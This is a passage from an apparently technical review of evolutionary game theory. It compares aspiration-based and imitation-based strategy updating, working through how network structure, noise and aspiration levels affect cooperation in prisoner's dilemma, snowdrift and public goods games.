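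The result is less robust when aspirations change over time. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic aspiration based on Win-Stay-Lose-Learn rule in Spatial Prisoners Dilemma Game*, let each player's aspiration move one percent towards its latest payoff in every round. With a starting aspiration of 1.6 and T = 1.2, cooperators first spread over most of the lattice. Their aspirations then rose slowly towards 4, the most a cooperator can earn, until a single defecting neighbour was enough to dissatisfy them, and cooperation collapsed. With aspirations fixed at 1.6 and the same T, 70 percent of players cooperate.

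*Heterogeneous aspirations promote cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma game* (Perc and Wang, 2010) uses "aspiration" to mean a preference for copying high-earning neighbours, and its players have no satisfaction threshold. A parameter u sets the strength of this preference. At u = 0 a player picks a neighbour at random, and larger values make it more likely to pick the most successful one. Only a fraction v of the players have this preference, and the rest always choose at random. Every player then copies its chosen neighbour with the Fermi probability.

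On a square lattice at a cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.02, with about half the players choosy, the share of cooperators rose from 18 percent at u = 0 to 87 percent at u = 1. The highest ratio at which cooperators survived rose from 0.022 to 0.31. Random regular and small-world networks gave similar curves with somewhat smaller gains. Despite the paper's title, most of the gain comes from u and little from the mixture of players. At u = 1, a population in which everyone is choosy does only slightly worse than the best mixture.

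Cooperation falls before it reaches a high level. Defectors do well at first and reduce the share of cooperators to between 20 and 30 percent. Then they run out of agents to exploit, and the remaining clusters of cooperators expand. Cooperators inside a cluster earn the most, so a cooperator at the edge that prefers successful models nearly always picks another cooperator, and defectors cannot break in. These are the compact clusters of classical network reciprocity, and the preference for successful models makes them harder to invade.

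Of the hybrid models, the one in Kroumi (2020), *Aspiration can promote cooperation in well-mixed populations as in regular graphs*, is the most useful to compare with the theorem, because its results are exact or nearly so and also concern weak selection. A randomly chosen player keeps its action with a probability that rises with its payoff minus its aspiration. Otherwise it copies the action of a neighbour, chosen in proportion to the neighbours' success. There is no mutation, so the population ends up all cooperating or all defecting. Selection favours cooperation if a single cooperator among N players takes over with a probability above 1/N.

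If cooperators and defectors aspire to the same level, a large regular network where each agent has k neighbours has the structure coefficient σ = (3k + 2)/(3k − 2). Cooperation in the donation game then needs a benefit-to-cost ratio b/c > 3k/2.

| Neighbours | σ under Kroumi's rule | b/c needed | b/c needed under death-birth updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 1.18 | 12 | 8 |
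| Well-mixed | 1 | no value is enough | no value is enough |

Cooperation is harder when agents have more neighbours, and hardest in a well-mixed population. This appears to contradict Zhou and colleagues, who found that σ equals 1 on every network.

### What the copying contributes

Kroumi also lets the two actions have different aspiration levels, and the condition for cooperation becomes α_D − α_C + 2b/k > 3c. It is worth rearranging:

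(α_D − α_C − c) + 2(b/k − c) > 0.

The bracket with the aspirations is positive when defectors' aspiration exceeds cooperators' by more than c, the same condition Zhou and colleagues found for pure aspiration dynamics in the donation game. The bracket with b/k is positive when b/c > k, the condition for death-birth updating, a pure copying rule. Kroumi's rule combines a self-evaluation step with a copying step. The number of neighbours, k, appears only in the second bracket, so at weak selection the network affects cooperation only through the copying step.

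With equal aspirations, the self-evaluating step makes cooperation harder. Cooperators earn less, so they are less satisfied and switch actions more often. The aspiration term is then −c, and the required b/c rises from k to 3k/2. If each type instead aspires to the most it could earn, b − c for cooperators and b for defectors, the term is zero and the condition is again b/c > k, as under death-birth updating. Aspirations can help cooperators in this model, but they help by the same amount on a lattice as in a well-mixed population, where cooperation is favored without any network if defectors' aspiration exceeds cooperators' by more than 3c.

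The other two hybrids have no formula that separates the parts, but they work the same way. Under win-stay-lose-learn, cooperators spread from clusters, and only where a dissatisfied defector can copy a cooperator with a higher payoff. In Perc and Wang's model, players update only by copying. In both models, aspiration determines when or whom players copy, and the network lets cooperators cluster, as usual.

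None of this conflicts with the theorem, which is about players who use no information about others. It would be a mistake to cite win-stay-lose-learn as evidence that aspiration dynamics restores network reciprocity, and equally a mistake to cite the theorem against it. (A population can also mix players who only copy with players who only self-evaluate, which is a different model again.)

### The result that still needs explaining

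Chen and Wang's players do not copy one another, so copying cannot explain their result. The theorem does not rule the result out, because it applies only when β is near zero, and β in such simulations is far from zero. The question is whether the network produced the peak in cooperation.

*Cooperation transitions in social games induced by aspiration-driven players* (2023) models self-evaluating players in a well-mixed setting, where cooperation changes with the aspiration level and the noise, sometimes gradually and sometimes abruptly. A peak in cooperation at intermediate aspiration on a network is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the network raises cooperation.

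*Cooperation in Networked Prisoner's Dilemma with Individual Learning Feedback*, a companion paper by Chen, Feng Fu and Wang, suggests that the network is not what raises cooperation. In its model, 2,000 players on Newman–Watts networks play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, and all update their strategies at the same time. Everyone aspires to 3 per neighbour, the reward for mutual cooperation. Satisfied players keep their strategy, and the others switch with a probability proportional to their shortfall.

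If cooperators are scattered at random and make up a share x of the population, a cooperator averages 3x and falls short of its aspiration by 3 − 3x, while a defector averages 1 + 4x and falls short by 2 − 4x. The flows in and out of cooperation balance when x(3 − 3x) = (1 − x)(2 − 4x), which gives x = 2/7, or about 29 percent, regardless of the number of neighbours. The simulations agreed well with this kind of calculation, and adding more shortcuts to the ring did not change cooperation.

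Chen and colleagues did get full cooperation from these players by letting each one count its neighbours' earnings from the interaction as well as its own. When both earnings count equally, mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each player, a cooperator and a defector each get 2.5, and mutual defection is worth 1. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the neighbour does, so the players no longer face a dilemma, with or without a network.

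The companion model's one weakness as a guide to the earlier paper is that it sets the aspiration level equal to R. Every cooperator with a defecting neighbour is then dissatisfied, so clusters cannot keep the cooperators at their edges. The network might have a larger effect at an intermediate aspiration level.

But simultaneous revision can produce high cooperation at an intermediate aspiration in a population with no network. An example is Wu and Rong's donation game with b = 1.1, c = 0.1 and α = 0.5, played in a very large well-mixed population where half the players cooperate at the start. Here β is 40 instead of 10, so that each player's average payoff counts as much as a total over four neighbours does on the lattice.

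1. Cooperators average 0.45 and defectors 0.55, so 88 percent of cooperators switch and 12 percent of defectors do. The share of cooperators falls to 12 percent.
2. Cooperators now average 0.03 and defectors 0.13. Practically everyone is dissatisfied and switches, and the share rises to 88 percent.
3. Cooperators average 0.87 and defectors 0.97. Everyone is satisfied, and the share would fall by less than one percentage point in the next 10,000 rounds.

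In the well-mixed population, two rounds of players switching strategies together raise cooperation as the clusters did on the lattice. Cooperation rose further on the lattice, reaching 100 percent at the best aspiration levels, so the lattice may add something, but most of the rise above one half does not need it. The same well-mixed population settles at about 43 percent cooperation if its members revise one at a time, because cooperators always earn 0.1 less than defectors and so switch more often. On the lattice, too, when Wu and Rong let players revise one at a time, the intermediate aspirations that had been best for cooperation became the worst.

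## The case that cooperation persists without clusters

Players who update by aspiration can sustain some cooperation without satisfied clusters, and even without a network. Consider the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and α = 0.5 in a large well-mixed population, where players revise one at a time and β is infinitely large. Suppose a share x of players cooperates, starting below one half. A cooperator earns 3x − 1, which is less than 0.5, so cooperators keep switching to defection. A defector earns 3x and is dissatisfied only when x is below 1/6. Below that point everyone is dissatisfied, and because most players are defectors, more players switch to cooperation than away from it. Above it, defectors stay put while cooperators keep switching. The share therefore settles at 1/6, where a defector's payoff from the remaining cooperators just meets the aspiration level.

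*Cooperation transitions in social games induced by aspiration-driven players* shows that in well-mixed populations without noise, full defection is stable only if P is above the aspiration level and S is below it.

### Aspiring to what the neighbours earn

The best-known network model of this kind lets the aspiration level vary. Amaral, Wardil and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic win-stay-lose-shift strategy with dynamic aspirations in evolutionary social dilemmas*, had each player aspire to the average payoff of its neighbours. A player switches to its other action with probability

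1/(1 + exp[β(own payoff − neighbours' average payoff)]).

Players do not copy one another. A player that earns less than its neighbours tries the opposite strategy, even if its neighbours are using the same strategy it is.

In simulations where players aspire to their neighbours' average, cooperators and defectors coexisted at every temptation T, both on a square lattice and on scale-free networks. Under the Fermi copying rule, cooperators on the square lattice nearly disappear once T passes about 1.04, because their clusters no longer protect them from defectors. For low noise and high temptation, Amaral and colleagues estimate the share of cooperators under the aspiration rule at about 0.209.

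The share is modest, but defectors would take over completely if the players were copying.

### How cooperation reaches second neighbours

A small example shows why cooperators do not need to cluster to persist. One cooperator is surrounded by a large field of defectors on a square lattice. They play the weak prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.5 and β = 10, and each player adds up its payoffs from its four neighbours. The four defectors next to the cooperator earn 1.5 each, and everyone else, including the cooperator, earns nothing.

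| Player | Own payoff | Neighbours' average | Chance of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cooperator | 0 | 1.5 | almost 100% |
| Defector touching the cooperator | 1.5 | 0 | almost 0% |
| Defector diagonal to the cooperator | 0 | 0.75 | 99.9% |
| Defector two steps away in a straight line | 0 | 0.375 | 97.7% |
| Defector further off | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The cooperator will defect as soon as its turn comes, and the defectors beside it are satisfied. But the eight defectors just beyond them earn nothing while their neighbours earn a lot, so they switch to cooperation, their only alternative. If players update one at a time, chosen at random, one of the eight will very probably start to cooperate before the original cooperator stops, so cooperation spreads past the defectors that profit from it.

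The result is a pattern like a checkerboard, with cooperators next to defectors and diagonal to other cooperators. Suppose that every player on a black square defects. A player on a white square then earns nothing whether it cooperates or defects, because all four of its neighbours defect. But its neighbours earn something, from this player or from other white squares, so it is dissatisfied either way and keeps alternating. White squares therefore cooperate about half the time and black squares hardly ever, so about a quarter of the population cooperates, not far from the estimate of 0.209. The pattern is fragile because at any moment about one black square in sixteen has no cooperating neighbour, earns nothing and may switch too.

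Other rules without copying produce similar patterns. *Ordering in spatial evolutionary games for pairwise collective strategy updates* (2010) compares copying with two such rules. In one, players respond to their own prospects, and in the other, pairs of neighbours revise together for their joint benefit. Both rules produced ordered arrangements of cooperators and defectors, which the paper likens to the alternating spins of an antiferromagnet, but copying did not. A linked cooperator and defector earn T + S together, so an alternating arrangement can give the population its highest possible total payoff if T + S is greater than 2R. In the weak prisoner's dilemma with T below 2, the total is lower than under universal cooperation.

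Fort and Viola (2018), in *Spatial patterns and scale freedom in a Prisoner's Dilemma cellular automata*, found that cooperation persisted with plain win-stay, lose-shift players. After a transient period, the share of cooperators on the lattice settled at a level that depended only on which range the ratio of temptation to reward fell in. There were two levels when players had four neighbours and four when they had eight.

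On scale-free networks, copying favours cooperation because a well-connected cooperator earns a high payoff and its neighbours imitate it. When players instead aspire to their neighbours' average payoff, a high-earning hub only makes its neighbours dissatisfied. Dissatisfied players switch to the other strategy, so a cooperator next to a cooperating hub may well start to defect. Hubs therefore no longer give cooperators the advantage they do under copying.

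### What changes when neighbours set the standard

Zhou and colleagues' theorem does not cover this model, because the model's players use other players' payoffs, although only as a standard of comparison. This affects the model's behavior at both the low and high ends of the noise range.

At low noise, clusters cannot last because a player's standard rises with the success of its neighbours. In the middle of a block of cooperators, each player and all its neighbours earn 4, so the player is exactly average and switches with probability one half. With a fixed aspiration of, say, 2, the same player would be satisfied. Clusters are therefore absent from this model because its standard moves, and their absence is not evidence that players with fixed aspirations fail to form them.

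Near coin-flipping, the network stops being irrelevant. Under the standard rule with averaged payoffs, the share of cooperators in the donation game is 1/2 − βc/8 on every network. Now let the player aspire to its neighbours' average on a network where everyone has k neighbours. When it cooperates, each neighbour's average payoff rises by b/k, and so does the standard that the player has to meet. The share becomes

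1/2 − (β/8)(c + b/k).

With b = 3, c = 1 and β = 0.1, the share of cooperators is 47.8 percent with four neighbours, 48.3 percent with eight and 48.8 percent in a large well-mixed population. A cooperator raises the payoffs of those it compares itself with, and this has a larger effect when there are fewer of them. So at weak selection, this rule produces slightly less cooperation on a sparse network than in a well-mixed population.

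In a large well-mixed population with T = 1.5, and with payoffs and β on the same scale as in the table, the flows into and out of cooperation balance at 22 percent cooperators. Most of the persistence at ordinary noise levels therefore comes from the aspiration rule, not the lattice. If the noise is ten times smaller, the well-mixed share falls to 10 percent, because every defector earns more than the average and hardly any switch. On a lattice, some defectors always have no cooperator beside them and a high-earning defector as a neighbour, which puts them below the local average and makes them more likely to switch. So small neighbourhoods do seem to help at very low noise, but by spreading cooperators out rather than clustering them.

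### Mixing copiers with players who do not copy

On lattices, mixing players who sustain cooperation by clustering with players who sustain it by scattering often produces less cooperation than the average of the two unmixed populations.

Amaral and Javarone (2018), in *Heterogeneous update mechanisms in evolutionary games*, mixed Fermi imitators with innovators who never change their way of updating. Like the players of Gao and colleagues, each innovator compares its payoff with what the other action would have earned, rather than with an aspiration level. This rule is known as myopic best response or logit updating. In the weak prisoner's dilemma, innovators surrounded by defectors switch half the time. This switching, which depends on S being equal to P, sustains cooperation among them.

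Amaral and Javarone found that in a well-mixed population, innovators help cooperation when T is above 1 and harm it when T is below 1. Solving their equation for T = 1.5 and noise 0.1 gives no cooperators if everyone imitates, 20 percent if half the players innovate, and 24 percent if all do.

On a square lattice of 10,000 players, however, mixed populations had fewer cooperators than populations made up entirely of imitators or entirely of innovators when the temptation T was between about 0.8 and 1.04. Cooperation collapses under pure imitation at the top of this range, so the clusters within it are already weak. Innovators scatter cooperators and defectors across the lattice, which dissolves the imitators' clusters and lets imitating defectors exploit cooperators of both types. At T = 1, the number of imitating defectors rose until innovators made up a fifth of the population, even though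 there were fewer imitators overall. Amaral and Javarone saw the same dip on triangular lattices, random networks and scale-free networks, in each case close to the temptation at which cooperation fell in a pure population.

Players with real aspiration levels also lower cooperation. Takesue (2019), in *Roles of mutation rate and co-existence of multiple strategy updating rules*, placed imitators and fixed-aspiration players on a lattice with eight neighbours each, with β = 10 and all players updating at once. At an aspiration of 0.5 per neighbour, adding aspiring players to a population of imitators reduced cooperation, mostly among the imitators. Random mutation reduced it further. Cooperation withstood mutation better in populations of mostly aspiring players, because defectors stuck among other defectors became dissatisfied and went back to cooperating.

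The exception came when aspirations were low and mutation was frequent. With an aspiration of 0.1 and one player in ten choosing at random each round, cooperation in mixed populations often exceeded the weighted average of the two pure populations by more than ten percentage points. An aspiration of 0.1 sets a target of 0.8 for a player with eight neighbours, so a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour earns 1 and will probably keep cooperating. At an aspiration of 0.5, it would need more than four cooperating neighbours. Because easily satisfied cooperators rarely switch, imitators can sustain cooperation around them. Players with high aspirations cooperate about half the time but switch too often to help their neighbours.

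*Evolutionary game dynamics of combining the imitation and aspiration-driven update rules* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2019) reports the same reversal in its abstract, for a model where individuals follow the aspiration rule with a certain probability and otherwise imitate. In the prisoner's dilemma, the aspiration rule promoted cooperation in well-mixed populations and inhibited it in structured ones. In coordination games, it did the opposite. *Cooperation guided by the coexistence of imitation dynamics and aspiration dynamics* (2017) found that cooperation in a structured population was lowest when a moderate share of players updated by aspiration. When players could change their update rule as well as their action, one of the two rules eventually took over.

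Which rule takes over depends on the game. Danku, Wang and Szolnoki (2018), in *Imitate or innovate*, let imitation and myopic best response compete on a square lattice, with players passing on their way of updating to neighbours who earned less. In the snowdrift game, best response won almost everywhere except at T close to 1. Players using it settle into a checkerboard of cooperators and defectors, which suits a game where the best reply is to do the opposite of one's partner. Noise widened best response's lead, because copying errors damage a block of cooperators while mistakes do little harm to a checkerboard. In the stag hunt, where R > T > P > S and the best reply is to match one's partner, a checkerboard offers no advantage and imitation generally won.

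Adding a small cost to best response complicated the result. With a cost of 0.1 and S = 0.8, the winner changed three times as T rose from 1 to 2. Danku and colleagues left out the prisoner's dilemma because their lattice almost always ended in full defection, whichever rule was in use. Scattered cooperators survive under best response only when cooperating against a defector gives the same payoff as defecting, as in the weak prisoner's dilemma, or a higher one, as in the snowdrift game.

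The mixed models are good evidence that clusters of imitators are easy to break up. They are weaker evidence about whether a network helps players who all use aspirations, because in most of them the imitators benefit from the network and lose that benefit when other players arrive.

### Why copying has a ceiling

Foster and colleagues proved that under copying rules, cooperation's long-run share cannot exceed one half in well-mixed populations where every defector earns more than every cooperator. This ceiling helps to explain how far cooperation can go without clusters. Their proof compares the real process with an imaginary one in which, in each state, everybody gets the payoff of the worst-off defector. This makes cooperators more attractive to copy and defectors no more attractive, so the imaginary process favors cooperation at least as much at every step. But when all payoffs are equal,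 the rule treats the two actions identically, and with unbiased mutation each has a long-run share of one half, so cooperation can have at most that share in the real process.

The argument also requires that, when payoffs are equal, starting with more cooperators never leads to fewer later. The standard copying rules meet this condition.

Aspiration dynamics avoids the ceiling because players compare their payoffs with their own aspirations rather than with other players' payoffs. Suppose four players play a public goods game in which each can put 1 into a pot. The pot is multiplied by r = 6 and split equally among all four. If two of the others contribute, a player who joins them earns 18/4 − 1 = 3.5, while the one defector earns 4.5. An imitator would tend to copy the defector. But if the player stopped contributing, it would earn only 12/4 = 3. With an aspiration of 3.25, it is satisfied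 when it cooperates and dissatisfied when it defects, so it tends to cooperate.

The example works because r is larger than the number of players, N, and each unit contributed returns one and a half units to the contributor. Contributing is then in a player's own interest, and the dilemma exists only for people who compare themselves with others. Foster and colleagues varied the parameters for groups of two to eight players. Cooperation under aspiration dynamics exceeded one half in 90 percent of the cases with r above N and in none of the cases with r below N. In a simulated group of 100, it only slightly exceeded one half.

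On a lattice, clusters can raise cooperation above the ceiling of one half, even when agents imitate. In Nowak's three-by-three block of cooperators, the one at the centre earns 8, more than any defector, since the best-placed defector earns 4.65.

Players with a fixed aspiration face a similar limit in a real dilemma. A defector earns at least as much as a cooperator with the same neighbours, so it is no more likely to switch. In the long run, as many players must start cooperating as stop, so cooperators can be the majority only if they tend to have more cooperating neighbours than defectors do. A checkerboard has the opposite arrangement, since its cooperators have no cooperating neighbours and its defectors can have four.

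## How noise changes the answer

Clusters and checkerboards form only if players respond to what they earn. Published models differ about ten-thousandfold in how strongly players respond, and this is easy to miss because researchers express the noise in different ways.

### Putting the studies on one scale

Under the standard rule, β multiplies the gap between a player's average payoff per neighbour and its aspiration level. Comparing a study that uses another convention requires rewriting its formula in terms of that gap.

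Wu and Rong use β = 10, which they write as κ = 0.1, with payoffs summed over four neighbours. This is equivalent to β = 40 with averaged payoffs, which are a quarter as large.

Converting θ to β takes more work for the model in *Cooperation transitions in social games induced by aspiration-driven players*. It divides the gap between a player's payoff and aspiration by the largest gap that the player's action could produce, and then by the noise θ. The paper's main prisoner's dilemma has R = 1, S = −0.5, T = 1.5 and P = 0. If α = 0.6, a cooperator can end up 0.4 above its aspiration or 1.1 below it, so its largest gap is 1.1. A defector can end up 0.9 above or 0.6 below, so its largest gap is 0.9. At θ = 0.02, β is therefore 1/(0.02 × 1.1), or about 45, for cooperators and 1/(0.02 × 0.9), or about 56, for defectors. Both values of β change with α even if θ stays the same. Because the two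 actions have different values of β, α does not cancel out at high noise, although it does under the standard rule.

*Aspiration-driven strategy evolutionary dynamics under strong selection* (Li and Guan, 2022) averages the payoffs and uses the standard formula, so its β of 100 needs no conversion.

| Study | Noise as published | β on averaged payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, network simulations | β = 0.01 | 0.01 |
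| *Simple property of heterogeneous aspiration dynamics* | β = 0.01 to 9 | 0.01 to 9 |
| *Cooperation transitions in social games induced by aspiration-driven players*, α = 0.6 | θ = 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 | about 2, 10 and 50 |
| Wu and Rong | κ = 0.1, payoffs summed over four neighbours | 40 |
| Li and Guan | β = 0.1 and 100 | 0.1 and 100 |

Payoff size matters too, because multiplying every payoff and aspiration by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten. Foster and colleagues let β rise only to 2, but their players contribute up to four units each on average. A contribution of four units at β = 2 affects switching as much as Wu and Rong's cost of 0.1 would at β = 80.

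In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, with α = 2, a player earning nothing switches 50.5 percent of the time and a player earning 5 switches 49.3 percent. On Wu and Rong's lattice, with α = 0.5, a single neighbour can change what a player does next: a defector with one cooperating neighbour switches almost every time it revises, while a defector with two switches 12 percent of the time.

### Near coin-flipping, a network effect is too small to see

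At β = 0.01, the first-order formula gives a cooperation level of 49.9 percent in the donation game with c = 1. The network can affect this level only through terms in β² or higher.

The β² term can be worked out for a regular network. Two linked players whose actions match earn R each or P each, and two whose actions differ earn S and T. If R + P is larger than S + T, matching pairs are more satisfied on average and break up less often. With k neighbours per player, two linked players match with probability

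1/2 + β(R + P − S − T)/(16k).

This changes what players earn, and so shifts the share of cooperators, relative to a large well-mixed population, by

β²(R − S + T − P)(R + P − S − T)/(128k).

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, R + P (4) is less than S + T (5), so the network lowers cooperation. With six neighbours, the average number in the simulations by Zhou and colleagues, the drop at β = 0.01 is about 0.0001 percentage points. The random error in each of their data points is roughly 0.002 percentage points, more than ten times as large. In the donation game R + P always equals S + T, so the term is zero and any network effect is smaller still.

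### What happens as β rises

The theorem also covers the sparsest possible network, a population split into pairs, which can be solved exactly at any β. The next table compares the long-run share of cooperators in this network with that in a large well-mixed population. Both play the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and players revise one at a time.

| β | Well-mixed, α = 0.5 | Pairs, α = 0.5 | Well-mixed, α = 1.2 | Pairs, α = 1.2 |
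|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49.9% | 49.9% | 49.9% | 49.9% |
| 0.1 | 48.7% | 48.7% | 48.8% | 48.8% |
| 1 | 37.1% | 38.0% | 40.5% | 40.2% |
| 10 | 20.3% | 33.3% | 38.3% | 33.3% |

At β = 0.1, neither the network nor the aspiration level makes a visible difference to cooperation. At β = 10, both do. The pairs cooperate more than the well-mixed population at the lower aspiration level but less at the higher one.

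At low noise, cooperation in a well-mixed population again settles near the share at which defectors just reach their aspiration. That share is α/3, or about 17 percent for α = 0.5 and 40 percent for α = 1.2. In pairs, a third of players cooperate at either aspiration level. If one player cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator earns −1 and soon defects. Both then earn 0, and one of them switches back to cooperating. The pair has one cooperator two thirds of the time and none the rest of the time. Without noise, a network of pairs therefore raises cooperation if α is below 1 and lowers it if α is above 1.

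Pairs are an extreme case. Players with four or eight neighbours average over more partners, so their results are likely closer to the well-mixed ones. But the example shows that the theorem cannot extend to the level of cooperation at β = 10.

All the cooperator shares in the table are below one half. Lim and Wittek solved the well-mixed case numerically at strong selection and also found that cooperators were always a minority under the standard rule.

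### Without noise, the starting point can decide the outcome

*Cooperation transitions in social games induced by aspiration-driven players* is the fullest study of low noise. It covers large well-mixed populations, with 10,000 players in the simulations, and allows any payoffs and any aspiration level, including negative ones. According to the paper, researchers usually set R = 1, P = 0 and α between 0 and 1. This excludes cases where α is below both R and P or above both.

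In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, a defector earns 1.5ρ on average, where ρ is the share of cooperators, and a cooperator earns 1.5ρ − 0.5. If there is no noise, players revise one at a time and α = 0.6, a defector is satisfied when ρ is at least 40 percent and a cooperator when ρ is at least 73 percent.

1. If fewer than 40 percent cooperate, everyone is dissatisfied. Defectors are the majority, so more players switch to cooperation than away from it, and ρ rises.
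2. If between 40 and 73 percent cooperate, defectors are satisfied and cooperators are not, so ρ falls.
3. If more than 73 percent cooperate, everyone is satisfied and nobody ever switches.

A population that starts with 10 or 50 percent cooperators therefore ends at 40 percent, while one that starts at 90 percent stays there. The same reasoning gives the outcome for other aspiration levels.

| α | Start at 10% | Start at 50% | Start at 90% |
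|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 20% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Raising α from 0.2 to 0.3 cuts cooperation from 50 to 20 percent in a population that starts evenly split, because cooperators earn 0.25, which no longer satisfies them. Raising α further brings cooperation back up, because defectors need more cooperators to exploit before they are satisfied. At α = 0.9, everyone is dissatisfied when half the players cooperate, so they all keep switching and the share of cooperators stays at one half.

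The frozen populations are in absorbing states, which can be full cooperation, full defection, or any mixture in which all players reach their aspiration. A plot of cooperation against α can therefore show high cooperation at low aspirations merely because the simulation started with many cooperators.

Besides absorbing states, the paper identifies states that attract the population from both sides, like the 40 percent in the example. Full cooperation attracts nearby populations only if T < α < R. That never happens in a prisoner's dilemma, where T exceeds R, so a lone defector among satisfied cooperators is satisfied too.

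### Noise can cause jumps, and they can take a long time

With any noise, every player has some chance of switching, so there are no absorbing states. If the noise is small, though, several stable levels of cooperation can remain, and the initial state still determines which one the population reaches.

One example in the paper is equivalent to a coordination game in which matching players earn 1, mismatched players earn −2, and α = 0. Without noise, a population ends in full defection if less than a third cooperate at the start, in full cooperation if more than two thirds do, and evenly split if the share is in between. As θ rises, the low and high outcomes move gradually towards the middle, reaching about 18 and 82 percent cooperation before they vanish at θ ≈ 0.18 (β ≈ 2.8 for these payoffs). Cooperation then jumps to one half. Even without a network, a small change in noise can therefore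 change the level of cooperation by more than 30 percentage points.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the effect of noise also depends on the length of the run, measured in time units in which each player gets one chance to revise on average. At θ = 0.02, cooperation after 200 units, which the paper treats as comparable to an experiment with people, is much the same as without noise. After about 100,000 units, it has fallen to a lower level that no longer depends on how the run started.

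This can happen very slowly, as it does when 90 percent cooperate at the start and α = 0.6. A cooperator then earns 0.85, which is 0.25 more than it aspires to, and at θ = 0.02 it switches about once in 86,000 chances. After 200 time units, 89.8 percent still cooperate. But each cooperator that defects lowers the payoffs of the rest, and after about 1,400 units cooperation collapses to 39 percent. If α is 0.5 instead, the same calculation gives a wait of about 590,000 units before the collapse, so cooperation would still be close to 90 percent after 100,000 units.

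The same problem affects networks. In the population of pairs with α = 0.5 and β = 10, two partners who both cooperate keep doing so for about 1.6 million time units on average. If half the players cooperate at the start, a quarter of the pairs begin that way, and a simulation of ordinary length would show about 50 percent cooperation instead of the long-run 33 percent.

According to the paper, most earlier work on aspiration dynamics considered only high noise and sometimes reached contradictory conclusions about network reciprocity. High noise cannot explain all of the disagreement, because Wu and Rong's lattice had noise low enough (β = 40) that the starting state and the length of the run can affect the result.

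### Frozen patterns on a network

Aguilar-Janita, Khalil and colleagues (2025) extended the same model to lattices and scale-free networks in *Cooperation, satisfaction, and rationality in social games on complex networks*. They expected the weak-selection result to fail once players respond moderately or strongly to payoffs. They also expected reciprocity to be weaker than under imitation, because neighbours affect what a player earns but not whom it copies.

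Without noise, the outcome on a network depends on whether each player is satisfied with the payoff from its own neighbours. In the prisoner's dilemma above with α = 0.6 and four neighbours, a cooperator needs three cooperating neighbours to be satisfied, for an average payoff of 0.625, and a defector needs two, for an average of 0.75.

Cooperation can be either more or less secure on a lattice than in a well-mixed population. If 90 percent of players on a lattice cooperate, scattered at random, about 5 percent of the cooperators have at least two defecting neighbours. These cooperators are dissatisfied and defect, which can make their cooperating neighbours dissatisfied in turn. In a well-mixed population with the same share of cooperators, nobody would change strategy. But a lattice with a repeating pattern of two rows of cooperators and one row of defectors stays at 67 percent cooperation.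 In a well-mixed population with that share, cooperation would fall to 40 percent.

Aguilar-Janita and colleagues derived conditions under which full cooperation or full defection is stable on a network, based on the player with the fewest neighbours. In a simulation that did not meet the condition for full cooperation, the share of cooperators fell and then rose to 100 percent, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. At intermediate aspirations, they found abrupt changes without noise, and cooperation did not always rise or fall steadily as noise increased. Many of these results come from networks of 100 players with one run per data point, so they are better evidence of which kinds of outcome occur than of exact levels. In the prisoner's dilemma, networks produced substantial cooperation at low noise and moderate aspirations when all players revised at once.

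### Evidence from intermediate and strong selection

In the 2015 simulations with eight players, the ranking of the two actions stayed the same at larger β. These simulations covered only two snowdrift games, both with R = 1, S = 0.5 and P = 0, one with T = 1.2 and the other with T = 2. The players aspired to 0.3 or 0.6. The simulations did not test the prisoner's dilemma.

In a large well-mixed population, the ranking holds for any β. When exactly half the players cooperate, a cooperator averages (R + S)/2 and a defector (T + P)/2, neither of which depends on β. Players with the higher average payoff switch less often, so a population that starts evenly split moves towards the action favoured by the theorem and cannot cross back. This argument does not apply to networks, where cooperators and defectors can have different numbers of cooperating neighbours.

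*Simple property of heterogeneous aspiration dynamics* covers the range between weak and strong selection most continuously, with β from 0.01 to 9. Players play a five-player public goods game with a contribution cost of 1 and an aspiration of 1. The paper compares a well-mixed population with a square lattice of 576 players, where each player joins five groups, its own and those of its four neighbours. Some players use the standard switching formula, and the rest use one with a similar shape.

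The paper predicts the lattice results with a pair approximation, which tracks how often linked players have matching actions but ignores larger patterns. The approximation agrees with the simulations up to about β = 3, then becomes less accurate, though it remains fairly close up to β = 9. The paper attributes this to a player's payoff also depending on its neighbours' neighbours, which matters more as players respond more strongly to payoffs. Patterns larger than a pair therefore have little effect in this game until β exceeds about 3.

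The paper's weighted-average result for populations that mix two switching formulas holds closely beyond weak selection (small β). In the public goods game, the simulations and calculations stay within 0.2 percentage points of the weighted average for β below 1 and within 2 points up to β = 9. For well-mixed populations, the paper shows that deviations from the average begin at order β³.

Under strong selection, a better payoff can also reduce cooperation rather than increase it. In the well-mixed version of this game, if all players use the standard formula and β = 9, about 49 percent cooperate when the pot is multiplied by 1.5. Only 33 percent cooperate when it is multiplied by 4.5, because defectors then need fewer contributors to reach their aspiration.

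Li and Guan simulated 10,000 players on a lattice, each with four neighbours, who revised their strategies one at a time. They used a snowdrift game with R = 1 − r/2, S = 1 − r, T = 1 and P = 0, where r is the ratio of cost to benefit. At β = 0.1, the share of cooperators stayed close to one half and fell slightly as r rose. This is in line with the first-order formula, which gives 50.6 percent at r = 0 and 49.7 percent at r = 1. At β = 100, cooperation was much higher at low r, then dropped sharply at a critical value of r, which was lower for higher aspirations. Random regular networks and small-world networks gave similar curves.

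Cooperation drops because cooperators become dissatisfied. With α = 0.7, a cooperator with no cooperating neighbours earns 1 − r, which falls short of its aspiration once r exceeds 0.3. With one cooperating neighbour that threshold is r = 0.34, and with two it is 0.4. Li and Guan report that cooperation at this aspiration rises slowly as r goes from 0.25 to 0.35, then starts to decline.

They present these results as an effect of strong selection, and the evidence for that is good. The evidence for an effect of the network is much weaker, because they did not simulate a well-mixed population. In a large well-mixed population playing this game, a defector's average payoff equals the share of cooperators. With α = 0.7 and a small r, cooperators are satisfied and defectors keep switching until at least 70 percent of the population cooperates.

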